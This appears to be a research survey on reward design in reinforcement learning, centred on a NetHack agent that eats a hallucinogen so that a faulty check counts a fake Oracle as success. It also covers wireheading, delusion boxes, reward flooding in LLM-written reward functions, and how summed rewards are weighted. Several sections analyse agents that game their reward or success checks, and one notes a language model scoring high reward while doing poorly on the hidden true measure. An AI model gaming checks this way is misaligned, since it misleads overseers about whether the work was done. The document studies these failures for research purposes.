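Most of the evidence favours an unlocked exploit. A shifted optimum requires a task reward whose own best policy is good, but the oracle reward gives the exploit full reward. When the researchers fixed the check so that hallucinated Oracles no longer counted, an agent trained on the same two rewards learned to find the real Oracle.

The last stage of the exploit also goes against the intrinsic reward, because the agent passes up the rewards for fighting while it waits beside a monster. Only the task reward gives it a reason to wait.

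The intrinsic reward doesn't obviously favour hallucinating over travelling either. An agent travelling to the Oracle earns intrinsic reward for the new doors, monsters and staircases it passes. If both routes were equally likely to succeed, travelling would probably earn the higher summed reward. The agent more likely chose hallucination because it was easier to find and succeeded more often.

One serious objection is that both routes earn the same 500 points, so even a small intrinsic reward might decide which is better for an agent that could manage either. This would be a mild form of shifted optimum, with the intrinsic reward as a tie-breaker. The rewording experiment fits that account fairly well, since a slight change to the intrinsic reward changed the route. But the experiment fits the unlocked-exploit account just as well, because the new rewards may have led the agent to discover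 the stairs before the mold. The lower success rate with the repaired check counts against a tie, at least for agents as skilled as these.

#### A test that would decide

A fairly simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would train an agent on the sum of the two rewards until it reliably hallucinates the Oracle, then lower the intrinsic weight α₁ to zero and continue training on the task reward alone. In the news site example, removing the sharing reward leaves scores of 10, 0 and 8, so the scandals score lower than careful reports. If the hallucination is a shifted optimum, it should likewise disappear once the intrinsic reward is removed, but if it is an unlocked exploit, it should persist because the task reward still reinforces it.

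For the oracle task, the possible results would mean the following:

- If the agent goes on hallucinating, the task reward is enough to sustain the exploit.
- If it switches to travelling down the dungeon, the intrinsic reward had made hallucination the better choice.
- If it stops succeeding by either route, the result is ambiguous. The task reward may simply be too distant to keep the agent's survival skills in place.

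The researchers could reduce the risk of an ambiguous result by lowering the weight gradually. They could also start some test games with the hero already hallucinating beside a monster, so that the agent needs few skills to complete the exploit. They would also need to continue training long enough, since an agent may stick to a habit that still earns a high reward even when a better policy exists. A second group of agents, trained for just as long with the original weights, would show which changes come from the extra training.

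An even more direct experiment would never add the two rewards. The researchers would train an agent on the intrinsic reward alone, then replace it with the task reward. If this agent also learned to hallucinate the Oracle, the exploit would need a skilled agent and a faulty check, but the rewards would not have to be added together. Klissarov and colleagues report neither experiment.

### How the notion differs from reward hacking

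In their paper, Klissarov and colleagues describe the agent as hacking the reward function, and cite Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, for the term. Informally, reward hacking means that an agent optimises an imperfect substitute for the true reward, called a proxy, and does badly by the true reward as a result. The formal definition concerns a pair of reward functions. Two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

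J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from one policy to the other improves the return under one reward and worsens it under the other. Neither policy has to be the best available. Skalse and colleagues chose this form because training often ends short of the best policy and can pass through unexpected policies on the way.

They illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room has a true value of 1. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because no change that raises the proxy lowers the true value. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable. The robot then gets a higher proxy reward for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although cleaning those two has twice the true value.

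Unhackable pairs turn out to be extremely rare. Among all policies that may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. A later summary by Skalse, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, explains why for policies that can also take past events into account:

- Suppose two rewards never disagree, and neither gives all policies the same value. Then one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both.
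- A policy that plays the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise can reach any return in between. Every other policy therefore matches such a mixture, at λ = a under the first reward and λ = b under the second.
- If a and b differ, take the mixture halfway between them. It beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the rewards disagree after all.
- Hence a = b for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

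The oracle task easily meets the definition. Suppose one policy hallucinates the Oracle in 30 per cent of games and another finds the real one in 10 per cent. The first policy earns more under the coded reward, averaging 15 points per game against 5, but the second is better by the intended goal, on which the first scores zero.

The definition of reward hacking covers the exploit whether the proxy is a single reward or a sum. Misalignment by composition is a claim about how the hacking arose, and checking it means comparing three agents, two trained on one reward each and a third trained on the sum. In both kinds of failure described above, the agent hacks the sum. Reward hacking is the broader term, since many cases involve only one reward.

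Skalse acknowledges that unhackability is a strong requirement, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, calls it too restrictive. They propose a definition that compares the agent with a reference policy, some existing way of behaving. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must first correlate with the true reward when the reference policy acts. It is then hackable if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy:

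J_true(π*_proxy) < J_true(π_ref)

In the oracle task, whether hacking occurred depends on which agent is used for comparison. The agent trained on the task reward alone never finds the Oracle, so an agent that only hallucinates her does no worse, and by this standard there was no hacking. The hallucinating agent does do worse than the agent that learned to go down the dungeon after the rewording. However, the formula refers to the best policy for the proxy, and nobody has shown that the trained agent is close to it. Premise 1 has much the same problem, because whether the sum made things worse also depends on the comparison agent.

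### Delusion boxes and wireheading

The exploit most resembles an idea from *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), a theoretical paper published twelve years before Motif. Ring and Orseau imagine an agent with a delusion box, which lets it alter its own observations before it receives them. The box applies a function d, which the agent can program as it likes, to each observation from the world, and the agent receives d(observation). If d changes nothing, the agent sees the world as it is.

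Ring and Orseau ask which kinds of ideal agent would use the box. A reinforcement-learning agent would, because its reward is part of what it observes and it can set that part to the maximum of 1. If P is the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r̄ is the reward it expects without using it, it will start using the box at the latest when

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an ordinary reward of 0.5 therefore uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

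Another of the paper's four agents is closer to the one in NetHack. It seeks a goal, judges success only from its observations, and halves the value of success for each step of delay. If it can fake the goal in n steps but would need m steps to actually reach it, it uses the box when the probability P is greater than 2^(n − m). With n = 5 and m = 20, a probability of about 0.00003 is enough. An agent that seeks correct predictions would also use the box, because it can make its observations perfectly predictable. Only the agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, since it learns nothing about the world from observations it produces itself.

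Each agent in this comparison has a single goal, so the problem can arise without composition. A competent agent and an observation-based reward are enough. Çağatan and Zhao found signs of the same problem in a grid world about watering tomatoes, where an agent can make all the tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini, with no second reward and no training on the task, collected an average reward of 13.26 but averaged 3.41 on the hidden measure of its actual performance. The prompt didn't explain the goal, however, so some of the gap may reflect confusion.

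NetHack's hallucination is a rather poor delusion box because the agent can only redraw the monsters at random until one looks like the Oracle, and can't program what it sees. Ring and Orseau compare using their box to human drug use, which is close to what the oracle agent does when it eats a hallucinogen.

One of Motif's lead authors calls the behaviour wireheading. The word alludes to experiments on rewarding brain stimulation, such as Olds and Milner's 1954 study of rats, cited in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. Some researchers use it more broadly than others. *AIXIjs* (2017) applies it to an agent that takes control of its reward signal or its sensors, and *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes agents that subvert either their evidence or their reward. The word fits under these broader definitions, since the agent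 distorts the picture from which the environment calculates its reward.

Other definitions of wireheading are narrower. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) applies the word to an agent that tampers with the implementation of its reward, such as the sensor that counts its score in a board game. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) restricts it to rewriting the reward function's source code and lists input tampering, which means manipulating the function's inputs, as a separate problem. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also treats input tampering separately and gives the delusion box as an example. The oracle agent alters the screen but not the code, so by these definitions it tampers with the input and does not wirehead.

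A more substantial reason to dispute the word is also that hallucination is an ordinary part of NetHack, and the agent brings it about with ordinary moves. It never leaves the game or interferes with the software that runs it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, from reward gaming, in which it exploits a badly specified reward. The oracle task's designers wanted the agent to stand near the Oracle, but their code checks for a symbol on the screen, so from this point of view the agent is gaming a bad specification.

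Skalse and colleagues consider the line between tampering and gaming somewhat imprecise. They point out that a reward function can forbid tampering if the state of the environment records the tampering's effects. NetHack meets this condition because the status line shows "Hallu" whenever the hero is hallucinating.

The choice of term still affects which repair seems appropriate. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better-specified reward, while wireheading calls for preventing the agent from gaining control of its reward signal. The researchers who repaired the oracle task left the agent in full control of its hallucinations but added one condition to the success check, after which the exploit was no longer rewarded.

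## When the added reward outweighs the task

The hallucinating agent exploited a faulty success check, but a summed reward can also fail when the task reward is sound. In a failure called swamping, the intrinsic reward is so large that the agent earns the highest total by collecting it and neglecting the task.

### The condition for swamping

Divide the agent's possible policies into those that complete the task and those that ignore it. A policy that ignores the task can earn only intrinsic reward. With J(π) again standing for the expected discounted return of policy π, swamping occurs when

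max over ignoring policies of α₁·J_int(π) > max over completing policies of [α₁·J_int(π) + α₂·J_task(π)]

The left side is the most reward the agent can get without doing the task, and the right side is the most it can get by doing it. When the left side is larger, further training only makes the agent ignore the task more reliably. The earlier three-state example, in which a bonus of 11 kept an agent away from a reward of 1,000, shows the same failure with average reward instead of discounted reward.

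A small reward can satisfy this condition because the agent can collect it again and again. If some loop of actions earns an intrinsic reward of c at every step, repeating it forever is worth

α₁·c + γ·α₁·c + γ²·α₁·c + … = α₁·c / (1 − γ)

If the agent collects the same intrinsic reward at every step indefinitely, the discounted total is 100 times a single reward at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 times at γ = 0.999. The agent receives the success reward R only once, and if success is T steps away, that reward is worth α₂·R·γᵀ at the start.

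How much the distance matters depends on how much reward the agent can get on the way to the goal. If the route gives no reward until the end, the agent has to give up the loop's reward while it travels, so it will always prefer the loop if the goal is far enough away. If the route gives as much reward as the loop, the agent gives up nothing by travelling, and the better option depends only on what happens when it reaches the goal.

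### Tasks that end on success

Many tasks end the game as soon as the agent succeeds, so success costs the agent all the intrinsic reward it could have earned afterwards. An agent standing next to the goal will hold back if

α₁·c / (1 − γ) > α₂·R

If the game continued after success, the agent would have no reason to wait, because it could take the task reward and then go back to its loop.

The same condition follows from a single step. Waiting one more step earns the agent α₁·c and lowers the value of success by (1 − γ)·α₂·R. If the gain exceeds the loss now, it will exceed it by just as much at the next step, so the agent never finishes. Suppose success is worth 1 and γ is 0.99. Each step of delay then lowers that value by 0.01, and any repeatable bonus above 0.01 per step makes endless delay the best policy. At γ = 0.999, a bonus of just over 0.001 is enough.

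Changing the discount factor γ can't remove the problem, because a low γ makes distant goals nearly worthless and a high γ makes an endless loop very valuable.

In the runs that used only the intrinsic reward, Klissarov and colleagues let the game continue after the agent reached the goal, and ended it only when the hero died. The agents trained on the sum of the intrinsic and task rewards played the ordinary versions of the tasks, which end when the agent reaches the goal.

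### The numbers for Motif

Motif's published settings allow a rough check of the inequality for the oracle task. Finding the Oracle adds 10 × 50 = 500 to the reward, and a caption with a normalised score of 1 adds 0.1 when it first appears. The values below are calculated from these settings, and Klissarov and colleagues do not report them.

| What the agent earns | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.999 |
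|---|---|---|
| Success immediately | 500 | 500 |
| Success 1,000 steps away | 0.02 | 184 |
| Success 5,000 steps away | Practically 0 | 3.4 |
| The same caption at every step, no episodic count | 10 | 100 |
| The same caption at every step, count exponent 3 | At most 0.12 | At most 0.12 |

Without the episodic count, the reward from a single repeated caption can outweigh the reward for reaching a distant Oracle. If the agent had to give up the caption to travel, the caption would be worth more than any Oracle over about 1,600 steps away at γ = 0.999, or about 390 steps away at γ = 0.99. With the count, these distances rise to about 8,300 and 830 steps, respectively.

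An agent can also keep looking for new captions, whose reward the count doesn't reduce. Suppose it sees a new caption worth 2 on every fifth screen. This is a generous assumption, since most screens show no message. At γ = 0.999, this stream is worth about 40, far less than 500 but more than the 3.4 for an Oracle 5,000 steps away. But the agent would also see new captions on the way down to the Oracle, so it doesn't have to choose between captions and progress.

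The calculation assumes a discount factor of 0.999, because neither the paper nor the training command in the code release specifies one. The agents presumably trained with the software's default. The training command does set a reward scale of 0.1. If this scale multiplies the whole sum, 500 becomes 50 and 100 becomes 10, and every comparison stays the same.

A cap on the size of individual rewards would matter more, because it would mainly reduce the large payment for success. The command doesn't set one, but the software may apply one by default. With a cap of 10 on the scaled reward, for example, the Oracle would be worth 10 instead of 50. At γ = 0.999, a caption repeated without a count would be worth exactly as much. With the count, the caption would be worth only 0.012, so a single repeated message still couldn't outweigh a nearby Oracle. (The "PPO Clip Value" of 1.0 in the paper's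 list of settings is a different limit, on how far the algorithm may change its estimates of future reward in one update.)

### Why the oracle exploit was not swamping

If the intrinsic reward outweighed the task reward, the agent would keep collecting captions and pass up the Oracle. The hallucinating agent instead gave up the captions it could have collected by fighting, in order to earn the task reward.

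During the long wait on the first level, the agent kills monsters and tries to eat their corpses, which earns intrinsic reward and also prepares the exploit. The two rewards therefore hardly conflict until the last stage, when the task reward is far larger, even though the wait looks more like a case of the intrinsic reward outweighing the task reward.

Raising the task weight makes swamping less likely, because it increases the right side of the inequality, but in the oracle task it would strengthen the agent's incentive to hallucinate. Raising α₂ from 10 to 100, for example, would make a hallucinated Oracle worth 5,000.

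Swamping could still have occurred in some of the games the agent failed. For instance, an agent that had already eaten a mold might have kept fighting instead of waiting. The published accounts describe only the successful games, so they don't show whether this happened.

### Loops without an episodic count

Motif shows this problem most clearly on the score task. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the episodic count, the agent fell into a loop of futile attempts to use armour and weapons. Motif was otherwise robust to a wide range of values for the count exponent and the threshold.

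The mixing weights help explain the loops. On the score task, both weights are 0.1, so a caption worth 1 adds as much reward as one point of game score. If a failed attempt to put on armour produces such a caption at every step, an agent playing properly would have to gain a point at every step to earn the same reward.

It is unclear from the description of this test whether the agents also received the score as a reward. If they did, the intrinsic reward outweighed a frequent task reward. Otherwise, the loops show only that the intrinsic reward by itself favoured useless behaviour. Either way, the captions had some use as signs of progress because better equipment helps a player, but they lost that use once the agent could produce them without getting the equipment.

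The crude wording-based reward that Zheng and colleagues tested failed in a similar way without its reduction for repeats. They had adapted it from ELLM, a 2023 method that rewards an agent when a description of its situation is close in meaning to a goal suggested by a language model. They represented each caption by the sum of standard numerical vectors for its words. The reward was the cosine similarity between this sum and the same kind of sum for a written goal, divided by the cube of the episodic count:

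r_int = cos(caption, goal) / N(caption)³

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Without the count, the success rate was zero on all three sparse tasks.

Many captions are probably somewhat similar to the goal, if only because they share common words with it. Without the count, an agent can therefore earn a steady reward by repeating whichever message is easiest to produce.

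Ignoring the task may not have been the best policy, even though the agent never succeeded. An agent that never reaches the goal never learns how large the reward for success is, so it can settle into a loop even if finishing would bring much more reward. Agents trained on the task reward alone also failed completely on these tasks. The test shows that the uncounted reward gave the agent no useful guidance, but not that it was worth more than the 500 points for success.

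### Reward functions that a language model writes as code

It is easier to tell whether an added reward outweighs the task when the reward's size is written in code. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write short Python functions that add bonuses to a task's reward. The language model writes these functions before training and, unlike Motif's annotator, doesn't judge individual messages.

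The experiments covered 13 environments. Nine came from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which an agent must find keys, open doors or cross rooms. The other four were simulated robot tasks, two in which an arm reaches for a target and two in which a body learns to run or hop. All agents trained with PPO, usually over ten random seeds.

The main comparison included the task reward alone, a function written in one attempt, a function revised up to three times after short test runs, and a function written by people. These are the average success rates on six of the grid worlds:

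| Grid world | Task reward only | One attempt | Revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The added reward helped most where agents almost never succeeded with the task reward alone, and it could make agents worse where they already did fairly well. On FourRooms, even the human-designed bonuses lowered the success rate. In the running and hopping tasks, no added reward reliably improved performance.

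#### Reward flooding

Wang and colleagues read the generated functions and found two common faults and a rarer one. Some functions misused the environment's interface, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions. A few offered bonuses too small to guide the agent. The other common fault, which they call reward flooding, is the closest to swamping. These functions give a small bonus at every step, and the total obscures the reward for completing the task.

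In their DoorKey 8×8 experiments, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5 per cent of games.

The inequality explains this result well. The agents trained with γ = 0.99, so walking forward at every step is worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, while MiniGrid's standard reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. Walking in a circle also requires turning, which earns nothing, but even if the agent turns on every third step, the circle is worth about 1.3, still more than reaching the goal.

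Another function for the same task gave a reward of 0.01 for every step on which the agent held the key before opening the door. If the agent never opened the door, these rewards would be worth 0.01 / 0.01 = 1. Opening it ended them and gave a single bonus of 0.25. An agent that knew the way to a nearby goal would still have done slightly better by opening the door, because the bonus and the reward for success add up to more than 1. But an agent that hadn't yet found the goal would have been giving up 1 for 0.25, so it would have had good reason to keep the door shut, even though the full task was worth completing.

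In a short test run with this function, the agent succeeded in 29 per cent of games. The language model then replaced the continuous bonus with a reward for getting further across the grid, and success rose to 67 per cent. After two more revisions, it reached 99 per cent in full training. The revisions also changed several other bonuses, so the improvement can't all be due to replacing the continuous bonus.

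The success rate on this task seems to depend mostly on the reward function. When the researchers fixed one function and trained with ten seeds, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. When they fixed the training seed and changed the function, the standard deviation was 47.5 points. In a fuller comparison of five functions with five seeds each, the function accounted for 96 per cent of the variation, although the uncertainty interval ran from 66 to 100 per cent.

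In another result, a different kind of added reward seems to have swamped the task reward. When the researchers combined a function from the language model with Random Network Distillation, the novelty reward also used as Motif's main comparison, success on DoorKey 8×8 fell from 58.3 to 0.1 per cent. On the smaller DoorKey task, the novelty reward alone cut success from 99.8 to 13.2 per cent, but at a tenth of the weight, agents succeeded every time. Since only the weight changed, the novelty reward had probably been too large for the task.

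#### Detecting and preventing the flood

When the added reward outweighs the task reward, an agent earns a high total reward but rarely succeeds at the task. Wang and colleagues' system checked for this pattern and issued a warning when the average reward in a test run exceeded 0.5 while the success rate was below 20 per cent. The language model then received the warning along with its code and tried to repair the reward function.

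This test can raise false alarms because an agent that is still learning may also earn many bonuses before it starts to succeed. On KeyCorridor, removing the warning raised average success from 71 to 100 per cent, but each version had only three runs, and results on this task vary widely. The running and hopping tasks have no success condition, so the software recorded every run as a failure. Average rewards were around 2,000, so the warning appeared each time, and the language model repeatedly removed useful parts of the reward.

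Preventing the fault may be easier than detecting it. In a later test, the researchers gave the language models a full description of the interface and told them to avoid repeated rewards and prefer one-time bonuses. With this guidance, functions that Haiku 4.5 wrote in a single attempt reached 79.2 per cent on DoorKey 8×8, up from 58.3 per cent. Those written by two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, reached 91.1 and 99.5 per cent. Revising the functions after test runs produced no statistically reliable gain for any of the three models on either task tested.

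The better prompt changed several things at once, so the advice against repeated rewards may account for only part of the improvement. The results still suggest that designers can often avoid flooding if they know about it and can write the reward as explicit rules. It is harder to avoid with a reward like Motif's, where the designers don't set the value of each message themselves.

### Payments for the wrong behaviour

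A loop is especially harmful when the agent receives a reward for something that isn't progress at all. Such a reward is a false positive. A false negative occurs when the agent does something useful and receives no reward.

A false positive can raise the left side of the inequality, because an agent may collect the mistaken reward while ignoring the task. A false negative can only lower the intrinsic reward the agent earns. Even if useful behaviour earns no intrinsic reward, the right side still contains the task reward. False negatives can therefore make a task hard to learn, but they can't cause swamping unless something else rewards the agent for ignoring the task.

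Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied these errors in rewards from vision-language models, which process both images and text. The model turns the agent's recent behaviour and a written instruction into vectors, and the agent receives a reward based on the cosine similarity between the two vectors. The instructions came from an expert's walkthrough, which split each task into smaller steps.

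The researchers trained agents in three difficult environments: Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft; *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with sparse rewards; and "Go To Seq", a MiniGrid task that requires a long series of movements. They tested two vision-language rewards. One scored only the current image, while the other compared changes in the agent's situation with the instruction. For comparison, they also trained agents with DEIR, which rewards novel observations and uses no instructions. Agents guided by the vision-language rewards often did worse than agents guided by novelty alone.

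To find out why, Huang and colleagues altered matching pairs of behaviour and instruction so that they no longer matched. They reversed the behaviour, negated the instruction, swapped two steps or removed one. The models still gave the altered pairs high scores. A model like this might reward an agent for servicing a machine before turning it off, because both required actions appear somewhere in the recording. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents tended to repeat the easiest rewarded actions, such as moving in a certain direction, instead of making the harder moves that had to be timed correctly.

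Zheng and colleagues found a similar weakness in their word-based reward for NetHack. They gave it two opposite goals, one to collect gold and avoid killing monsters and the other to kill monsters and avoid collecting gold. The agents behaved almost identically because the two goals contain nearly the same words. A version of ONI that used a language model's judgments did distinguish between the goals.

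Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that false positives are worse than false negatives. They treat the added reward as an estimate, h(s), of the future reward the agent can expect from state s. The correct value is V*(s), the return of the best policy from that state. If success earns a reward of 1 and is n steps away, V*(s) is γⁿ.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent is 50 steps from the goal, so the correct value of its state is about 0.61. A false positive credits the agent with an instruction it hasn't carried out. If carrying it out takes 20 of those 50 steps, the value is estimated as if only 30 remain, which gives about 0.74. This estimate is too high because the agent still has to go back and do the missing work.

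The researchers build on earlier theory about such estimates, which bounds how far the trained agent can fall short of the best policy. The bound still holds when estimates are too low, but a single estimate that is too high can violate the condition it depends on. A weaker guarantee doesn't necessarily mean a worse result, so this doesn't prove that every false positive does more damage than every false negative. The researchers therefore also trained agents with deliberately faulty rewards, and found that false positives lowered the final score more than false negatives did.

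Motif's reward also has false positives. "It's a wall." is among its highest-scoring messages, although walking into a wall achieves nothing. If the message's normalised score were 2, an agent that saw it at every step would earn 200 at γ = 0.999 without the episodic count and about 0.24 with it. Motif's threshold doesn't help, because the message scores well above it.

Huang and colleagues propose a different fix, called BiMI. It replaces the continuous similarity score with an all-or-nothing reward, so a partial match no longer earns a partial reward. A second term, based on how much information the behaviour and the instruction share, reduces the influence of unreliable signals. Agents trained with BiMI learned considerably better than those trained with the original rewards. But any false positive that passes the threshold still earns the full reward, and if the agent can trigger it repeatedly,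 the designer also has to limit repeated rewards.

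## How the weights are chosen and how much they matter

Lowering the intrinsic reward's weight is the simplest way to keep it from outweighing the task reward. Researchers usually choose the weight by trial and error and then hold it constant during training. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the weight can strongly affect learning, and that the right balance may differ between tasks, stages of training and situations within a game.

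### What a weight can and can't change

The best policy depends only on the ratio of the two weights. A policy's value under the summed reward is α₁·J_int(π) + α₂·J_task(π), so multiplying both weights by ten multiplies every policy's value by ten and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Motif's weights for the oracle task, 0.1 for the intrinsic reward and 10 for the task reward, therefore give the same best policy as 0.01 and 1.

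Learning also depends on the absolute size of the weights, because parts of the training algorithm don't scale with the reward. Motif's version of PPO includes a small bonus for varied actions. If both weights are divided by 100, this bonus becomes 100 times larger relative to the reward, and the agent may keep acting almost at random. Very large rewards cause a different problem, because PPO maintains an estimate of future reward, and Motif's settings let that estimate change by only about 1 per update. If the reward scale of 0.1 applies to the whole sum, success on the oracle task adds 50, and the estimate needs about 50 updates to catch up.

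No choice of weights repairs a faulty success check. For a policy h that hallucinates the Oracle and a policy t that travels to her, the difference in value is

α₁·[J_int(h) − J_int(t)] + α₂·[J_task(h) − J_task(t)]

If hallucinating succeeds in 30 per cent of games and travelling in 10 per cent, and each success adds 500, the second term favours hallucinating by 150 − 50 = 100, ignoring discounting. Travelling is then the better policy only if its weighted intrinsic reward is more than 100 higher. That requires more than 500 extra new captions with a normalised score of 2 at α₁ = 0.1, or more than 50 at α₁ = 1. A designer could push the agent towards the stairs by raising the intrinsic weight, but this also makes swamping more likely.

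A weight also multiplies the whole intrinsic reward, so the message "It's a wall." earns too much compared with other messages at every value of α₁.

### A reward without a natural unit

A task's designers choose how large its rewards are, such as 50 for finding the Oracle, but a reward learned from preferences has no such chosen scale. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores, so the learned reward's zero point is arbitrary.

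The zero point still affects the agent's behavior. At γ = 0.999, an extra 0.1 at every step would add up to 100 to the discounted return of an agent that stayed alive, while an agent that lost 0.1 at every step could increase its return by dying early. Motif's threshold and episodic count limit this effect, but a shift would still change the ratios between messages' scores. For example, adding 1 to scores of 1 and 2 raises the first from half of the second to two-thirds of it.

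The size of the differences is also a poor guide to value, because it reflects how consistently the annotator prefers one message to another. Suppose an annotator prefers "The door opens." to "It's solid stone." in 90 per cent of comparisons. The best-fitting difference between their scores is ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.2. If a new annotator prefers the door in 99 per cent of comparisons, the difference rises to about 4.6. Without normalisation, the same mixing weight would make this difference add about twice as much to the total reward, although opening a door is no more useful than before. To keep the old balance, the designer would have to cut α₁ from 0.1 to about 0.05.

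If the annotator always gives the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the final difference depends partly on when training stops. Klissarov and colleagues ran Llama 2 at a low temperature, 0.1, so it answers the same question almost identically each time. They trained the reward model for ten passes over the data, by which point its loss on a held-out fifth of the pairs had levelled off.

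This is why a mixing weight means little until someone has normalised the scores. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any uniform stretching, so the more consistent annotator no longer earns the agent more. However, it doesn't equalise the total reward on offer. Suppose the data contains ten equally common messages and the designer tries two prompts:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
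| Raw scores | Five at 1, five at −1 | One at 10, eight at 0, one at −10 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 4.47 |
| Best normalised score | 1 | 2.24 |
| Messages that earn a reward | 5 | 1 |
| Largest single reward at α₁ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Total for seeing every message once | 0.50 | 0.22 |

With the same weight, prompt B gives more than twice as much reward for the message it rewards most, but less than half as much in total. Changing the prompt or the annotator while keeping α₁ fixed may therefore also change the balance between the two rewards.

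This makes Motif's experiments with reworded prompts and smaller annotators harder to interpret. The paper lists a single intrinsic weight of 0.1, so a change in behaviour could come from a change in which messages earn a reward or in how much the agent can earn overall. Separately, when Klissarov and colleagues examined which messages each prompt favoured, they compared the messages' ranks because the raw rewards might have been on different scales. Repeating the reworded-prompt experiment at several intrinsic weights would show whether scale contributed to the switch from hallucinating to travelling.

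### The weights in Motif

Klissarov and colleagues tested different task weights on the score task. The agent did best when the task weight was around 0.1, the same as the intrinsic weight. As the task weight grew, the agent's score tended to fall. It eventually matched the score of an agent trained on the task reward alone, because a very large task weight makes the intrinsic reward negligible.

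But equal weights don't give the two rewards equal influence. In a game worth 1,000 points, the score contributes 100 to the sum. To earn as much from the intrinsic reward, the agent would have to see 500 new captions, each with a normalised score of 2. The intrinsic reward can still guide the agent because it often arrives when the score doesn't change, such as when a door opens.

The paper's table of settings gives a task weight of 0.1 for the score task, but its appendix on the comparison methods gives 1.0. The comparison runs may have used a different value, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. For an agent trained only on the score, the difference changes the scale of the reward but not the best policy.

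For the novelty rewards, the task reward's weight changes the ratio between the two rewards. Random Network Distillation ended up with an intrinsic weight of 0.5, so the task reward counted twice as much as the novelty reward if its weight was 1, or a fifth as much if its weight was 0.1. This uncertainty probably doesn't undermine the comparison, because the search over novelty weights covered a wide range of ratios in either case.

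The sweep covers only the score task, which has no success check to exploit. Neither Klissarov and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues report how often the oracle exploit occurs at different weights. The published account of the hallucinating agent describes a single setting, with a task weight 100 times the intrinsic weight, so it gives no direct evidence of whether a higher intrinsic weight would have made the agent go down the stairs or whether a lower one would have kept it from learning anything. To answer this, a sweep would also have to record how deep the agent went in each successful game.

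### The weights in ONI

Zheng and colleagues kept Motif's task weights but chose new intrinsic weights for the three versions of ONI. The last column of the table below shows the 500 points for finding the Oracle divided by the weighted reward for one good new caption. A caption is "good" if it is labelled helpful or, where the reward is a normalised score, if it scores 2.

| Method | Reward for a good caption before weighting | Intrinsic weight, score task | Intrinsic weight, sparse tasks | Good new captions worth one Oracle |
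|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2,500 |
| ONI, stored labels | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| ONI, classifier | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1,250 |
| ONI, comparisons | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5,000 |

The weights of different versions aren't directly comparable because the weight of 0.5 multiplies a label that is either 0 or 1, while the weight of 0.05 multiplies a normalised score. An approved message always gets a label of 1, so a more consistent annotator can't make it worth more, although one that approves more messages would still raise the total. The drawback of the binary label is that the agent earns the same reward for finding a few gold pieces as for finding hundreds.

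The version based on comparisons can't use Motif's fixed mean and standard deviation because its collection of judgments keeps growing, so it uses running values from the agent's own experience. This could make the effective weight drift during training. As the agent improves and sees more good messages, the mean should rise, and the same message would then earn less than it did at the start.

When Zheng and colleagues varied the intrinsic weight, the stored-label and classifier versions did better on the sparse tasks at higher weights and on the score task at lower ones. The comparison-based version was less sensitive to the weight, though higher weights still helped slightly on the sparse tasks.

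The result for the score task fits a balance between two competing rewards, but the result for the sparse tasks may have a different cause. Until its first success, the agent receives no task reward, so the ratio of the weights has no effect and a higher intrinsic weight only makes its rewards larger. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the larger scale of the rewards, for example because the bonus for varied actions is then smaller relative to them. Multiplying both weights by the same factor would test this, since it changes the scale but not the ratio.

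Several other settings affected the results by changing the reward itself:

- **The classifier's threshold.** The agent earns a reward when the classifier considers a message more than 50 per cent likely to be helpful. Other thresholds worked about as well, and so did using the probability itself as the reward. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifier's outputs end up close to 0 or 1.
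- **The number of labels.** When the researchers kept only one label in a hundred, the version with stored labels did much worse, while the version with a classifier held up.
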